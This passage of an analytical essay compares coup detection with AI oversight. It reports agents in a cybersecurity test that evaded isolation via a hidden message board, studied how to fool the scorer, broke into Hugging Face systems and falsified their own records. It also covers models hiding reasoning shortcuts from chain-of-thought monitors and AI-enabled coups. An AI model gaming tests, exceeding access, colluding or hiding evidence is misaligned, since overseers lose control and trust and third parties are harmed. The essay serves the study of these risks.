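In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other while they took a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

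Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how OpenAI found out. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a cybersecurity test but advise that the test need not stop |
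| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised system offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack first but said in its disclosure that it did not yet know which AI model was responsible (Willison, 2026). OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents misusing the system.

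OpenAI's mistake resembles the CIA's mistake in Cyprus more than the CIA's failure in Portugal, because OpenAI had the evidence and misjudged it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

The break-in also gives little support to the idea that misbehaving AI leaves no signs. Major Aldemir told Major O.K. about the Turkish plot in a car with the radio turned up, while the agents in the break-in left tens of thousands of written messages. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The difficulty was noticing the important evidence among so much material. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

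The agents gained high-level access across several of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on one of its machines, which left little time to act. The Turkish generals had even less time, but OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. If so, the incident is evidence of poor monitoring in one test rather than of the limits of the best monitoring. But companies also have to monitor the models they use internally, which may have weaker safeguards.

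Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also researched how to hide what they had done by falsifying or deleting their own records. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Future investigators may not be able to rely on such records as much as these investigators did.

### When models stop stating their shortcuts

Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This can reveal more than any evidence a coup investigator has, but how much it reveals depends partly on how developers train the model.

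In October 2026 Google reported that penalizing a model for the shortcuts it stated in its reasoning had made unstated shortcuts more common. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes a similar earlier case in which a model kept cheating to get a higher score but stopped mentioning this intention in its reasoning.

A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model stated would have concluded that the penalty was working. Kuran's theory implies that rulers who punish officers for complaining risk the same mistake. Training can discourage a model from writing something down without discouraging the behavior, so the monitor loses its evidence whether or not the model is deliberately hiding anything.

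This is another reason not to treat any recall figure as permanent. A test that works well on a model this year could work badly on the next one if the developer has trained away the signs the test depends on.

### Plots without accomplices

AI could also make human power grabs harder to detect than in the past, which would make the coup record a weaker baseline for detecting future human power grabs.

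Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators have needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader would need far fewer human supporters. 80,000 Hours suggests that a small group might eventually seize a government without other people's help.

Fewer accomplices means fewer possible informers. At a 1% chance of informing per person, the 38 members of the Turkish plotters' council had a 32% chance of including an informer. For a plot with only three human members, the chance is

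1 − 0.99³ = 0.03

The other 35 plotters might be AI systems, which could in principle also inform on the plot. A company could train its models to refuse to help with a coup and to report anyone who asks. That might make AI-enabled coups easier to detect than ordinary ones, because every AI system a plotter instructed would be a potential informer.

But copies of a model are less independent of one another than people are. If 1,200 people knew about a plot and each independently had a 1% chance of informing, the chance that all stayed silent would be less than 1 in 100,000. In OpenAI's account of discovering the break-in, the alerts came from monitoring tools and the confirmation from Hugging Face, not from any of the 1,200 agents on the message board. Most of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part in it. Some joined even though they recognized that it was outside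 their assigned task.

If every copy of a model behaves alike, a thousand copies provide no more protection against a plot than one, so a plotter who can find or train one model that keeps the secret can use as many copies as he likes. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to a model's training could also compromise the monitor, just as some of the officers who received Akar's orders in 2016 belonged to the plot.

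Past coups would also be a poor guide to where such a plot might occur. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies have almost never had coups, so statistical models rate their risk as low. Davidson and colleagues think AI-enabled coups could happen even there, and they consider leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. A forecaster would need to know who controls the most capable AI systems and who can check what those people do with them, but none of the coup models includes this information.
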